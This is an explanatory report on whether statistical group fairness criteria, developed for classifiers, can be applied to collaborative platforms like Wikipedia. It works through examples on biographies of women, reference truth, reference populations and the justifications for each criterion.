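# Applying group fairness criteria to systems that have no single classifier

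## What do group fairness criteria require, and which systems have no single classifier?

A group fairness criterion is a statistical condition that requires some rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, to be the same for every social group. Computer scientists gave the best-known criteria their present form in the 2010s with classifiers in mind. A classifier is a program that takes data about a person and returns a label such as "approve" or "refuse". Lenders, employers and courts had begun to rely on such programs, and critics suspected that they made more mistakes about some groups than about others.

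Unequal results also occur in systems without a classifier. Damadi (2025) points out in *L'équité dans les machines sociales*, a doctoral thesis from Quebec, that English Wikipedia has roughly four times as many biographies of men as of women. Volunteers wrote these articles one at a time, under rules that other volunteers had drawn up, and no program chose the subjects. Researchers have started to use the classifier criteria to describe such gaps, but this is awkward because a criterion written for a classifier presupposes a decision, a person it concerns and a right answer. An encyclopedia may have none of these in an obvious form.

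### The four criteria

The definitions use three variables. A is the group to which a person belongs. Y is the correct outcome for that person, such as whether a borrower would have repaid or whether an applicant could have done the job. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the outcome that the system produced. Y and Ŷ take only the values 0 and 1, and here 1 always stands for the favourable outcome. Y = 1 means the person merits acceptance, and Ŷ = 1 means the person was accepted. Work on criminal justice often uses the opposite coding. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a paper on programs that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, uses 1 for reoffending, which is the unfavourable outcome for the defendant.

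The reference truth, usually called "ground truth" in machine learning, is the standard that determines Y in each case. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom Y = 1. In the formulas below, the vertical bar means "given", so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of people in group a who got the favourable outcome.

Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable outcome at the same rate:

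P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Demographic parity does not depend on Y, so a bank that lends to 30% of the women and 30% of the men who apply satisfies it regardless of who repays. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the manual for the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, connects the criterion with the assumption that groups should receive resources in proportion to their numbers. That assumption is easiest to defend when the records of merit distort reality, or when they are accurate but the reality they record is unjust. If neither is the case, the measurement may mean little, according to the manual.

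Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, had two complaints about demographic parity. A decision maker could accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, and the percentages would still match. And where base rates differ, the criterion rules out even a flawless system, one in which Ŷ = Y for everybody. They proposed equal opportunity instead, which compares only the people who merit the favourable outcome:

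P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Statisticians call this rate the true positive rate. In a lending system that satisfies the criterion, people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. The criterion places no condition on the treatment of people who would default. Equalized odds, the stricter criterion in the same paper, adds one, by requiring equal false positive rates as well:

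P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

A system that makes no errors satisfies both criteria. Hardt and colleagues considered this a main advantage, because a lender who collects better data and makes fewer mistakes finds the criteria easier to satisfy. But both criteria depend heavily on Y, the reference truth. If past discrimination has shaped Y, a system can reproduce that discrimination and still have equal rates.

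Predictive parity turns the comparison round. It starts from the people who got the favourable outcome and concerns the share of them who merited it, which statisticians call the positive predictive value:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

For the bank, predictive parity means that the same share of borrowers repays in each group. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use the term for a stricter condition, which also requires that the share of rejected people who merited acceptance be the same in each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls that stricter condition "sufficiency" and keeps "predictive parity" for the condition on accepted people alone. This report uses the narrower meaning from here on.

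In practice, group fairness criteria require only approximate equality. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, write most of these criteria as a gap between two rates that must stay within a small tolerance. Other practitioners divide the lower rate by the higher and pass any system that scores above 0.8, a threshold taken from American employment law. According to Fairlearn, this threshold is not valid outside that branch of law.

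### Two groups of a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people from group a and 1,000 from group b apply for the same thing. In group a, 100 people are qualified, meaning they merit acceptance, and in group b, 50 are. The system accepts 80 of the qualified people from group a, 40 of those from group b, and nobody else. Somebody then objects to the difference in the number accepted and has the system also accept 40 unqualified people from group b.

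| | Accepted | Share of the whole group accepted | Share of the qualified accepted | Share of the unqualified accepted | Share of the accepted who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 80 | 8% | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Group b, at first | 40 | 4% | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Group b, after the change | 80 | 8% | 80% | 4.2% | 50% |

At first, equal opportunity holds, at 80% in each group. Equalized odds and predictive parity also hold, because no unqualified person from either group got in. Only demographic parity fails. The failure looks smaller as a difference between the groups' rates, which is four percentage points, than as a ratio, since members of group b get in half as often.

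The change achieves demographic parity but violates two of the other criteria. Equalized odds fails because 40 of the 950 unqualified people in group b are now accepted, compared with none of the 900 in group a. Predictive parity fails because only half of the accepted people in group b are qualified, compared with all of those in group a. Equal opportunity still holds, but only because it doesn't count unqualified people, such as the 40 newly accepted. Fairlearn repeats a textbook's warning that in cases like this, people who later compare the accepted applicants will find that those from group b performed worse, which gives the group a bad track record.

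A more careful official could first admit the ten qualified people in group b who had missed out. That would bring group b to 50 acceptances, or 5%, with no qualified people left to admit, so the remaining 30 acceptances would have to go to unqualified people. The official could instead cut group a to 40 acceptances, which gives both groups a 4% acceptance rate and admits nobody who is unqualified. But this violates equal opportunity, because a qualified person would have a 40% chance of acceptance in group a and an 80% chance in group b.

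The source of the trouble is the difference in base rates, 10% against 5%. A group's acceptance rate is made up of two parts:

acceptance rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

If both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

difference in acceptance rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × difference in base rates

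With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, the four percentage points. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or the system accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. So when base rates differ, a system that can distinguish qualified from unqualified people at all cannot satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity.

The system in the example satisfies predictive parity because it accepts no unqualified people. Suppose it also accepts a tenth of the unqualified people in each group, which adds 90 people in group a and 95 in group b. Equalized odds still holds, since the system accepts 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in both groups. But predictive parity fails, because 80 of the 170 people accepted in group a are qualified (47%), compared with 40 of 135 in group b (30%). The error rates are the same, but group b has fewer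 qualified people, so they make up a smaller share of those accepted.

### The impossibility results

This arithmetic became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to Chouldechova, journalists at ProPublica found unequal error rates, with Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the program, answered that it had predictive parity, meaning that about the same share of the defendants labeled high-risk in each group did reoffend.

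Chouldechova showed that both findings could be correct, and that given the data one brought the other with it. For any yes-or-no prediction,

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

where p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, which is the share of people with Y = 1 whom the system misses. Hold PPV equal across two groups and let p differ, and the two error rates cannot both be equal. The data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among the Black defendants 51% reoffended, among the white defendants 39%. The factor p / (1 − p) is therefore about 1.04 for one group and 0.64 for the other, so even with identical PPV and FNR the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be some 1.6 times as high. Moving the cut-off between "low risk" and "high risk" does not help, as long as predictive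 parity holds at the new cut-off. The formula does leave one way out. If PPV is 1 in both groups, both false positive rates are zero, and this is the situation in which the two groups of a thousand started.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for systems that give people a probability instead of a yes or a no. Their first condition is that scores match the share of positive cases within each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are positive cases. The second is that positive cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that negative cases do too. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Relaxing them a little doesn't help much, because a system that nearly satisfies all three must be close to one of those two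 cases.

Better data will not usually remove the conflict. Benger and Ligett note that even a score equal to each person's true probability generally breaks predictive parity, as they strictly define it, once a decision maker applies a single cut-off. In separate work, they found that relaxed versions of sufficiency and of separation (their name for equalized odds) trade off along a smooth curve when the data reveal a person's group, so a designer can give up some of one to get more of the other. The mathematics does not determine how much to give up. Chouldechova likewise writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that a system that passes a given statistical test may still do disproportionate damage, depending on how and where people use it.

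### Systems without a single classifier

None of the four formulas has a term for a model. Hardt and colleagues call criteria of this type "oblivious", because whether they hold depends only on the joint statistics of A, Y and Ŷ, not on how Ŷ was produced. Kleinberg and colleagues say their theorem applies equally when the scores come from "a system of human decision-makers". Anyone who has a list of people with each person's group, correct outcome and actual outcome can compute all the rates, whether the list comes from a program, a hiring committee or an encyclopedia.

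In the same paper, Hardt and colleagues proved that quite different causal arrangements can produce identical joint statistics, so no oblivious test can distinguish them, even though most people would judge them differently. An investigator can sometimes get round this by feeding a suspect classifier altered inputs and watching what changes, but nobody can rerun twenty years of volunteer editing with the names swapped.

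Damadi arranges the cases by how much of the outcome an identifiable program accounts for. COMPAS is at the high end. TaskRabbit and Fiverr, two online marketplaces for odd jobs and freelance work, are somewhere in the middle. Customers there rate workers, and a program uses the ratings to rank workers in search results. Auditors found that workers who appeared to be Black received worse ratings than equally qualified workers who appeared to be white. If this was prejudice, it came from the customers, and the ranking formula let it affect workers' positions in the search results. Wikipedia is lower still. It has rules about who may have a biography and some bots that help with checking, but no algorithm governs acceptance.

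Damadi calls such arrangements "social machines", meaning networks of people who interact on a digital infrastructure, with automated or semi-automated components among them. The term includes social networks and multiplayer games, but three kinds of system matter most here. On collaborative platforms such as Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map of the world, contributors build one shared product and can change or undo each other's work. Content systems without recommendations, such as a feed that lists posts newest first, apply the same simple rule to every post, and the attention a post gets depends on who follows its author and who is looking at the time. In crowdsourced production, an organiser divides a large job, such as labelling photographs or checking claims, among many people and combines their answers. In all three, software shapes the result by determining what contributors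 see first and what they can undo, but there is no single deciding component that an investigator could isolate and test.

Much of the research concerns Wikipedia, the subject of 85 of the 181 papers in Damadi's systematic review. *Fairness in social machines* (Damadi and Davoust, 2026), a later version of the review, extends it to 196 papers and six categories of system. It concludes that the biases arise from complex interactions among users and cannot always be attributed to a particular automated decision. Damadi adds that most audits of mixed systems never mention equalized odds or predictive parity, and instead measure bias in ways chosen to suit the case. According to the thesis, algorithmic fairness researchers deliberately left these systems aside because there was no algorithm to blame and repair. Its working hypothesis is that the technical design still contributes to the bias,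 and that changing the design could reduce it. This is plausible, but a gap between groups does not establish it, since the gap might have originated entirely outside the system.

### How one biography comes to exist

Many people affect whether a mid-career chemist gets an article on English Wikipedia. Journalists, prize committees and publishers have a large say because they determine what has been printed about her. A volunteer then has to think of her and want to write the article. If the volunteer is new to the site, the article usually starts as a draft, which another volunteer accepts or sends back with a request for better sources. More experienced editors can publish directly. Other volunteers then check new pages, with the help of bots and filters that flag copied text or likely vandalism.

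Any editor may still propose deleting the article on the ground that the chemist lacks notability, Wikipedia's test for whether a subject may have its own article, which depends mainly on coverage in independent reliable sources. Whoever turns up debates the proposal on a public page, normally for about a week. An administrator, a volunteer with extra powers, then reads the arguments and closes the discussion. If the article survives, someone can nominate it for deletion again years later.

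A dozen people and several pieces of software may affect whether a chemist has a Wikipedia biography, but most of the decisions involved are narrower than that. A reviewer, for example, judges a draft's footnotes. The most likely reason for a chemist to have no article is that nobody thought of writing one. Wikipedia has no record of these cases, whereas a bank keeps a file on the applicants it refuses. A researcher can still treat the entire platform as one decision system and set Ŷ = 1 for everyone who has an article, but that is a modelling choice that combines all of these steps into one.

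### Two kinds of harm

A difference in rates is a reason for complaint only if it leaves somebody worse off. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviews 172 papers and frameworks and sorts the harms they describe into five categories. Two of these come up constantly in the study of social machines.

Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised groups in areas that affect their material well-being, such as housing, jobs, credit or health care. Shelby and colleagues distinguish lost opportunities from economic losses. Job-matching software that ranks men's résumés above women's causes women to lose opportunities, which often leads to economic losses.

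Representational harm occurs when a system's output reinforces beliefs about social groups that keep an unjust hierarchy in place. The review lists six forms: stereotyping a group, demeaning it, erasing it, alienating its members, denying people the chance to define their own identity, and treating social categories as natural. One example of stereotyping is an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returned a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women. As an example of erasure, the review quotes a woman who searched for lesbian weddings while planning her own and got pictures of straight ones.

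Group fairness criteria suit allocative harm best. A person either gets a loan or does not, so a rate of loans is easy to define. Fairlearn presents demographic parity as a way to assess harms of allocation. Damadi and Davoust make the same connection for social machines, tracing allocative harm to unfair decision processes and representational harm to underrepresentation or biased portrayal.

The missing chemist belongs partly under each heading. If women chemists are systematically absent from an encyclopedia, that is erasure in the review's sense, and it affects every reader who comes away thinking that chemistry is a male profession. The chemist may also have lost something herself, perhaps an invitation to speak or a line in a grant application. But allocative harm is defined in terms of material well-being, and applying it to a missing biography stretches the definition, because a biography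 is very different from housing or medical care. The share of eligible women who have articles would reveal the absence, but not whether an existing article describes the chemist mostly as somebody's wife.

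## What must be specified before a criterion can be applied?

A bank's files show who applied for a loan, what the bank decided and, for the loans it made, who repaid. An analyst who wants to apply group fairness criteria to Wikipedia has to construct the equivalents. Damadi and Davoust's *Fairness in Socio-Technical Systems* (2023) reviews 75 papers on bias in Wikipedia and relates the biases to the fairness expectations used in machine learning research. Their 2026 review extends the comparison to other social machines, and Damadi's thesis gives the reasoning in full.

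### A snapshot read as a list of decisions

Damadi treats the contents of Wikipedia at one moment as a set of decisions. Damadi counts the presence or absence of a person's biography at that moment as the decision about her, even if no editor ever considered her. Damadi writes that ideally all notable people would have biographies and other people would not, so each decision can be correct or incorrect. With these choices, A is the person's gender, Ŷ is 1 if she has an article, and Y is 1 if she is notable.

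The thesis fits eleven kinds of bias to this pattern. They come from Wikipedia, online marketplaces and academic peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers. Seven of them are:

| Reported bias | Input | Outcome | Reference truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few biographies of women | Person | Has a biography or not | Notability |
| Excessive policing of editors without accounts | Edit | Kept or reverted | Wikipedia's rules |
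| Low ratings for some workers | Person | High or low rating | Quality of the service |
| Low acceptance rates for some authors | Paper | Accepted or not | Quality of the research |
| Few links to women's biographies | Biography | Linked to or not | None |
| Neglect of subjects that interest women | Article | Accepted or deleted | None |
| Poor service for some customers | Person | Receives the service or not | None |

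For Wikipedia reverts, the input is an edit, and the correct decision is to keep it if it follows Wikipedia's rules. The editor who made the edit suffers the unfavourable outcome when somebody undoes it. For marketplace ratings, the correct rating is the one that matches the quality of the worker's service. Ratings usually have more than two values, but Damadi argues that the model still works as long as some values are clearly more desirable than others.

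Five of the eleven biases have no reference truth, and for these, according to the thesis, demographic parity is the only criterion that can be applied. The other three criteria all depend on the reference truth, Y. In the case of links, no rule sets how many other articles should link to a chemist's biography, so an analyst can compare how often women's and men's biographies receive links but cannot count the links that are wrongly missing.

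This rule is slightly too strict. Hertweck and Heitz's *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* describes conditional statistical parity, which requires equal rates among people who share some characteristic that legitimately affects the decision. It needs no reference truth. The thesis reports such figures for the rental site Airbnb, where hosts decide whether to accept a guest. Hosts accepted 29% of African American guests and 49% of others, but among guests with positive reviews the figures were 56% and 58%.

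It is hard to show that the characteristic is legitimate. Hertweck and Heitz imagine bank clerks who are more lenient with men's repayment deadlines than with women's. A woman then has to be more reliable than a man to earn the same credit history, so a bank that accepts women and men with the same history at the same rate puts the women at a disadvantage. Airbnb reviews raise a similar problem. Guests can earn a review only after a host has accepted them, so a comparison of reviewed guests leaves out the people whom hosts kept refusing.

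Damadi excludes from the model the bias that male characters outnumber female ones in online games, because the input would be a fictional character, and a decision about a character does not directly affect any person. In the other cases the input is a person or something that belongs to one, such as a paper or an edit. The exclusion is sensible if fairness is owed only to whoever the decision is about, but it is hard to reconcile with the row on subjects that interest women. An article about such a subject doesn't belong to women as a group, and its author may be a man. If deleting it is unfair to women because they lose something they would have read, then women who play games have much the same complaint about the missing female characters.

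### The analyst's five choices

The table above covers the unit, the outcome and the reference truth. An analyst also has to choose a reference population and a way of assigning people to groups. Each choice can change the result, and for some platforms the necessary information does not exist.

The unit is whatever the analyst counts. Suppose ten women and ten men edit an encyclopedia. Nine of the women and all of the men are newcomers who make ten edits each, and 70% of each newcomer's edits survive. The tenth woman is a veteran with 900 edits, 99% of which survive. If the unit is an edit, the survival rate is 96% for women and 70% for men. If the unit is an editor, the average survival rate is 73% for women and 70% for men. Newcomers fared equally well in both groups, so the veteran accounts for the whole difference in each case. Counting edits is better for finding out how much of each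 group's work remains in the encyclopedia, while counting editors is better for finding out what a typical contributor experiences.

Choosing an outcome means deciding which event counts as favourable. For a biography, it could be the acceptance of a draft, survival in a deletion debate, or the existence of an article on the day of the snapshot. When an outcome has several values, the result can depend on the cut-off. If four workers in one group have ratings of 5, 5, 4 and 4, and four in another have 5, 4, 4 and 4, the groups have equal rates of high ratings when "high" means 4 or more, but the first group's rate is twice the second's when it means 5. An outcome can also combine events that have different causes. The thesis describes research on Airbnb in Dublin which found that hosts were 20% to 30% less likely to accept male same-sex couples, mainly because hosts did not reply; few explicitly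 refused. Recording only "accepted" and "not accepted" combines silence with refusal, although a ban on discriminatory refusals would do little about hosts who never answer.

The reference population supplies the denominator of every rate. A bank can use its applicants, but most people with biographies never applied for one, so the analyst has to say who the candidates were. In July 2019, according to figures in the thesis, 17.9% of Wikipedia's biographies were of women. That is a share of articles, and demographic parity concerns the rate at which people get them. If s is the share of biographies that are of women and p is the share of women in the reference population, then

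women's rate ÷ men's rate = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

The result depends on the population chosen for comparison. When 17.9% of biographies are about women (s = 0.179) and half the population is women, a woman is 22% as likely as a man to have a biography. If the population includes only people in prominent careers, and women hold a fifth of those careers, the same articles give a figure of 87%.

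The size of the population also matters if the analyst subtracts the two rates instead of dividing them. Far less than 1% of humanity has a Wikipedia article, so the rates for women and men, measured over all of humanity, differ by a tiny fraction of a percentage point. Wikipedia would then pass almost any test that requires a small difference.

It is fairly easy to assign the subjects of biographies to groups, since an article usually makes the person's gender clear, but much harder to assign contributors. Damadi notes that editors without accounts might differ from registered editors in gender or race, but that nobody can confirm this because their demographics are unknown. Researchers studying the treatment of editors often use a label that the platform records instead. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, for example, is about Wikipedia moderators who take the lack of an account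 or a profile page as a sign that a user may cause trouble.

Account status is a weak substitute for gender, though it is worth studying in its own right. Suppose moderators consider only account status, reverting 30% of edits from people without accounts and 10% of edits from people with them. Suppose also that 60% of women's edits and 50% of men's come from people without accounts. The reversion rates are then 22% for women and 20% for men. The gap between women and men is only two percentage points, compared with 20 between the two kinds of account, and it would reverse if women used accounts more often than men did. An analyst who doesn't know the editors' genders cannot tell which of these situations holds.

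Labels also limit which injustices a study can find. Hertweck and Heitz note that comparing women with men cannot reveal unfair treatment of non-binary people, and that separate comparisons by gender and by race may miss harm to Black women in particular. Damadi found no research on social machines that examined bias against non-binary or transgender people, and his own study of American state legislators left out the eight in these groups because there were so few. He suggests that gender, race and culture dominate the literature partly because they are easy to observe from names and pictures. Religion and sexual orientation appear less often, perhaps because there is less bias or because it is harder to measure.

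The reference truth is missing in five of the eleven cases, and even where one exists it may be in dispute. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* treats many of the decisions involved in formulating a problem as questions of how to measure something abstract. Notability, for example, has no direct measure, so researchers use stand-ins such as a scientist's prizes, citations or newspaper profiles, each of which can have its own bias. Damadi compares two studies that used different stand-ins and reached opposite conclusions about whether notable women had articles as often as notable men.

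If an analyst used the verdicts of Wikipedia's own editors as the standard of notability, Y would equal Ŷ for everyone whose case the editors had considered. Equal opportunity would then hold by definition, because having an article would be what made someone notable. *"Too Soon" to Count?*, by Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi, analysed pages that editors had nominated for deletion and found that editors apply the notability guidelines unevenly across race and gender, so using their verdicts could also build the suspected bias into the standard. Similarly, if the main evidence of a worker's quality is her customers' ratings, an analyst cannot use those ratings to check whether the customers were fair.

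An analyst therefore needs a standard from outside the process under study. For notability, this could be a printed reference work or a list of prizewinners. For reverts, people who do not know the editor's identity could judge each edit against the rules. Prize committees have favourites, and judges disagree about what the rules require, but an outside standard at least makes it possible to find that the platform's decisions were wrong.

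### What a criterion assumes about benefits and claims

After making all five choices, the analyst still has to justify the criterion. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) connects the standard criteria with philosophical theories about how to share benefits and burdens. Its framework covers decisions by people as well as by programs. The framework's four parts are how much a decision benefits or harms the person concerned, which social groups to compare, what gives some people a stronger claim than others, and what pattern the distribution should have.

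They call the benefit "utility" and give it one value for each combination of outcome and merit. There are four of these, since a person may be accepted or refused and may or may not merit acceptance. The feature that separates people with different claims is J, the "claim differentiator". All the standard criteria then take the same form:

average utility given J = j and A = a equals average utility given J = j and A = b

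Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to everyone, refusal is worth 0, and everyone has the same claim, so J has no effect. A group's average utility is then the share of its members who were accepted, and the condition is demographic parity. If J is merit and only people with Y = 1 count, the average becomes the true positive rate and the condition becomes equal opportunity. The choice of 1 and 0 does not matter, because adding a constant to every utility or multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the condition unchanged.

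Applied to biographies on Wikipedia, the four criteria make these assumptions:

| Criterion | Whose claims count | What determines the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone in the reference population, equally | Having an article |
| Equal opportunity | Notable people only | Having an article |
| Equalized odds | Notable people, compared with each other, and other people, compared with each other | Having an article |
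| Predictive parity | People who have articles | Being notable |

Baumann and colleagues describe the assumptions a bank accepts when it adopts equal opportunity. The bank assumes that a loan is worth the same to every woman and every man, that only people who would repay have a claim to one, and that the consequences for people who would default do not count. It also assumes that equal acceptance rates among people who would repay are desirable even if both women and men end up worse off. Baumann and colleagues note that there are good reasons to dispute each assumption. For instance, a loan may help or ruin someone who fails to repay it.

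The assumption about benefit is doubtful for Wikipedia as well. Damadi mentions people whose enemies used their biographies to damage their reputations, and a person known for a single embarrassing episode may prefer to have no article. Baumann and colleagues use an invented example about a cancer drug to show how much this can matter. A patient loses 0.4 of a year of healthy life for each year with untreated cancer, nothing if treatment succeeds, and 0.8 if it causes severe side effects. A patient whose chance of avoiding side effects is p therefore expects to lose 0.8 × (1 − p) with the drug, which is less than 0.4 only when p is above one half. The hospital already treats everyone above that level. Patients from a minority group more often suffer side effects, so fewer of them get the drug. To equalise treatment rates, the hospital would have to give the drug to minority patients whom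 it will probably harm, or withhold it from majority patients whom it would probably help.

The assumption about claims needs a different kind of argument. According to Hertweck and Heitz, comparing people with the same Y is appropriate if Y is unbiased and morally justifies the difference in treatment. Notability only partly meets the second condition. The rule requires coverage in independent sources because volunteers cannot write a reliable article without them. This gives the encyclopedia a reason to have an article, but it does not show that the subject deserves one. A careless politician with a long record of newspaper coverage is more notable than a brilliant chemist whom no journalist has interviewed. Equal opportunity is still a useful check on whether editors apply the rule evenly. To call the result fair to the chemist, one would also have to show that the rule tracks something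 that could support her claim to an article.

Hertweck and Heitz, like Fairlearn's manual, defend demographic parity where the differences between groups result from injustice, but they add that enforcing equal rates must at least not harm the disadvantaged group. The defence is plausible where universities kept women out of chemistry or newspapers ignored the women who worked in it, but less so where the groups differ for harmless reasons. New biographies of women could do harm if they were so poorly sourced that other editors deleted many of them.

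Predictive parity is the hardest to justify as fairness to the people concerned. Economists have long used a version of it to detect discrimination. If a bank lends to men with at least a 30% chance of repaying but requires 70% from women, the women who get loans will repay more often. Damadi cites a similar finding from peer review: articles by researchers at a journal's host institution later receive fewer citations, on average, than articles by outsiders, which suggests that the journal held its own researchers to a lower standard. But Hertweck and Heitz warn that thresholds can't be reliably inferred from results. If one group has many applicants who are almost certain to repay and the other has many borderline cases, repayment rates will differ even if the bank applies the same threshold to everyone. They find predictive parity more plausible for decisions that work as information, such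 as a warning that a particular driver should not rent a Ferrari. A person who acts on such a warning needs it to be equally reliable for every group.

The last assumption, which all four criteria share, is that the right pattern is equality. The standard objection in philosophy, known as "levelling down", is that one can achieve equality by making the better-off group worse off, without helping anyone. Suppose 80 of 100 notable men and 30 of 50 notable women have articles. Editors could satisfy equal opportunity by writing ten more articles about women, but deleting 20 articles about men would satisfy it just as well.

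Baumann and colleagues list several alternatives. "Maximin", which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, selects the arrangement in which the worst-off group does best. "Prioritarianism" maximises total benefit but gives extra weight to the worst-off group, and "sufficientarianism" requires only that every group reach some minimum. An analyst can also combine patterns, for example by requiring equality only where it makes no group worse off. For the 150 people above, this combination would rule out the deletions.

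An encyclopedia has more room for these alternatives than many institutions do. Damadi gives the example of a university with 55 places and 220 qualified applicants, 200 men and 20 women. Admitting 50 men and five women satisfies equal opportunity, at 25% of each group, but every additional woman would take a man's place. Wikipedia has no fixed number of articles, but its volunteers' time is limited, and an editor who writes about a woman chemist might otherwise have written about a railway station. Equal rates are useful for detecting a problem, but as a target they permit remedies that nobody would want.

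### People described, contributors and readers

The discussion so far has mostly treated the subject of a biography as the person owed fairness. Hertweck and Heitz restrict their analysis to the people being decided about, and say that a criterion that is fair to them may look different to the decision maker or to society. In a social machine, at least three groups have a claim to fairness: the people the content describes, the people who contribute it, and the people who read it.

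Suppose a man writes an article about a woman engineer, and other editors delete it. The engineer may lose some public recognition, the author loses an evening's work and perhaps his enthusiasm for the project, and a student who later searches for women engineers finds one fewer. An analyst studying fairness to subjects would record an unfavourable outcome for a woman, while one studying fairness to contributors would record an unfavourable outcome for a man. Across many such cases, they could find that women are disadvantaged as subjects but not as authors, and the two results would be consistent.

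The people an encyclopedia describes have the most natural claim to equal treatment, but many of them are dead and gain nothing from an article. If the absence of a seventeenth-century woman astronomer is unfair to anyone alive, it is probably unfair to readers, or to women astronomers whose history the encyclopedia leaves out. Their harm is representational rather than allocative, and an acceptance rate is a much poorer measure of a reader's loss than of the harm from a rejected loan.

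Contributors fit the decision model better. They submit something, others accept or reject it, and the rejection affects them personally. In principle Wikipedia's rules supply a reference truth for each edit, but the group label is usually missing. The model also covers only people who have already decided to contribute. Damadi treats low participation by women as a separate problem that does not meet the definitions of harm by itself but may be a symptom of harm elsewhere and a cause of further bias. If hostile treatment drives the most discouraged women away, their edits disappear from the data, and the survival rate for women's edits may even improve.

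No obvious decision is made about each individual reader. An analyst could treat each search as the unit and count it as favourable if the reader finds an adequate article. Equal rates would then mean that women's and men's searches succeed equally often. This is a reasonable way to interpret the bias against subjects that interest women, and it would also account for the missing game characters. But it requires data about who searches for what, which is harder to obtain than the gender of a biography's subject and raises privacy questions. Predictive parity is also most clearly useful here. A reader who takes an article's existence as a sign that its subject matters has reason to want that sign to be equally reliable for female and male subjects, whatever the subjects themselves may want.

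### Does the model leave out too much?

These specifications reduce a long social process to a table of zeros and ones. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that fairness belongs to whole social and legal systems, and that researchers on fair machine learning are mistaken to treat it as a property of a program. They describe five "traps" that researchers fall into by leaving out the social context.

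One of these, the "framing trap", concerns where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Selbst and colleagues discuss programs that estimate whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Such a program may come with a guarantee that racial disparity stays below some limit if judges use certain thresholds. But judges follow the program's recommendations only some of the time, and they may depart from them more often for one group than for another, so the guarantee may not hold for the people who actually go to jail. Their remedy is to include the human decisions in the system and assess the final result. Damadi's snapshot already does this, because it records the state of the encyclopedia after editors, reviewers, administrators and bots have all had their effect. On this point it is better placed than most studies of algorithms.

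The "formalism trap" is a more serious problem for the snapshot. Selbst and colleagues argue that no formula can capture fairness completely, because fairness also depends on procedure, context and political argument. In their example from employment law, firing a worker because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may not be, although she loses her job either way. The snapshot also leaves out procedure. Suppose two women, both chemists, have no article because reviewers rejected their drafts. One reviewer rejected a draft because it cited only the chemist's own website, and the other rejected a well-sourced draft because he assumed that the chemist's husband had done the work. Both women have Ŷ = 0. The reference truth may show that the second decision was an error, but it doesn't show the prejudice that makes the decision offensive.

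Political argument matters because volunteers still disagree about what notability should require. Selbst and colleagues object that anyone who codes one definition of a contested concept into a system takes a side, often without a transparent process. A researcher who uses the current notability rule as Y accepts that newspapers and publishers should have as much influence as they do over who counts as notable, while using a list of prizewinners instead gives that influence to prize committees.

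The natural reply is that the model is only a way of measuring. A difference in rates does not show its own cause, and the analyst need not claim that anyone deliberately decided against women. Damadi observes that most explanations of bias in machine learning refer to training data, the past examples from which a program learns. Social machines have no training data, so even if the criteria carry over, the causes may be quite different. He therefore studies causes in a separate step, by tracing how one bias on Wikipedia contributes to another.

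The reply answers the charge that the model misdescribes how Wikipedia works, since a measurement does not have to imitate the process that produced the result. But the model does more than measure, because the choice of reference population determines in advance which inequalities count against Wikipedia. Suppose newspapers have ignored many women chemists. If the reference population is all chemists with a certain number of publications, that neglect counts towards Wikipedia's gap. If it is chemists with substantial press coverage, the ignored women are left out before the calculation starts, and Wikipedia may appear entirely fair.

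Publishing a measurement can also change what people do. Selbst and colleagues mention credit scores and publication counts, which people learned to game once the numbers affected their prospects. Editors who wanted to raise the share of women with articles could write hundreds of two-sentence biographies, which would increase that share but do much less to improve the encyclopedia.

Analysts have to simplify, however, because they could not measure anything if they had to include everything. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, accept that any complex system requires abstraction and say the fault lies in leaving out context that matters. They distinguish "information hiding", in which the details remain available behind a simpler surface, from "information neglect", in which the person who builds the model discards them. When editors have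 deleted a biography, the snapshot mostly hides information, because a researcher can still read the debate. If nobody ever wrote about a person, there is no debate to read, and a researcher who wants to include that person has to find the name somewhere other than Wikipedia.

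## What would demographic parity mean for an encyclopedia?

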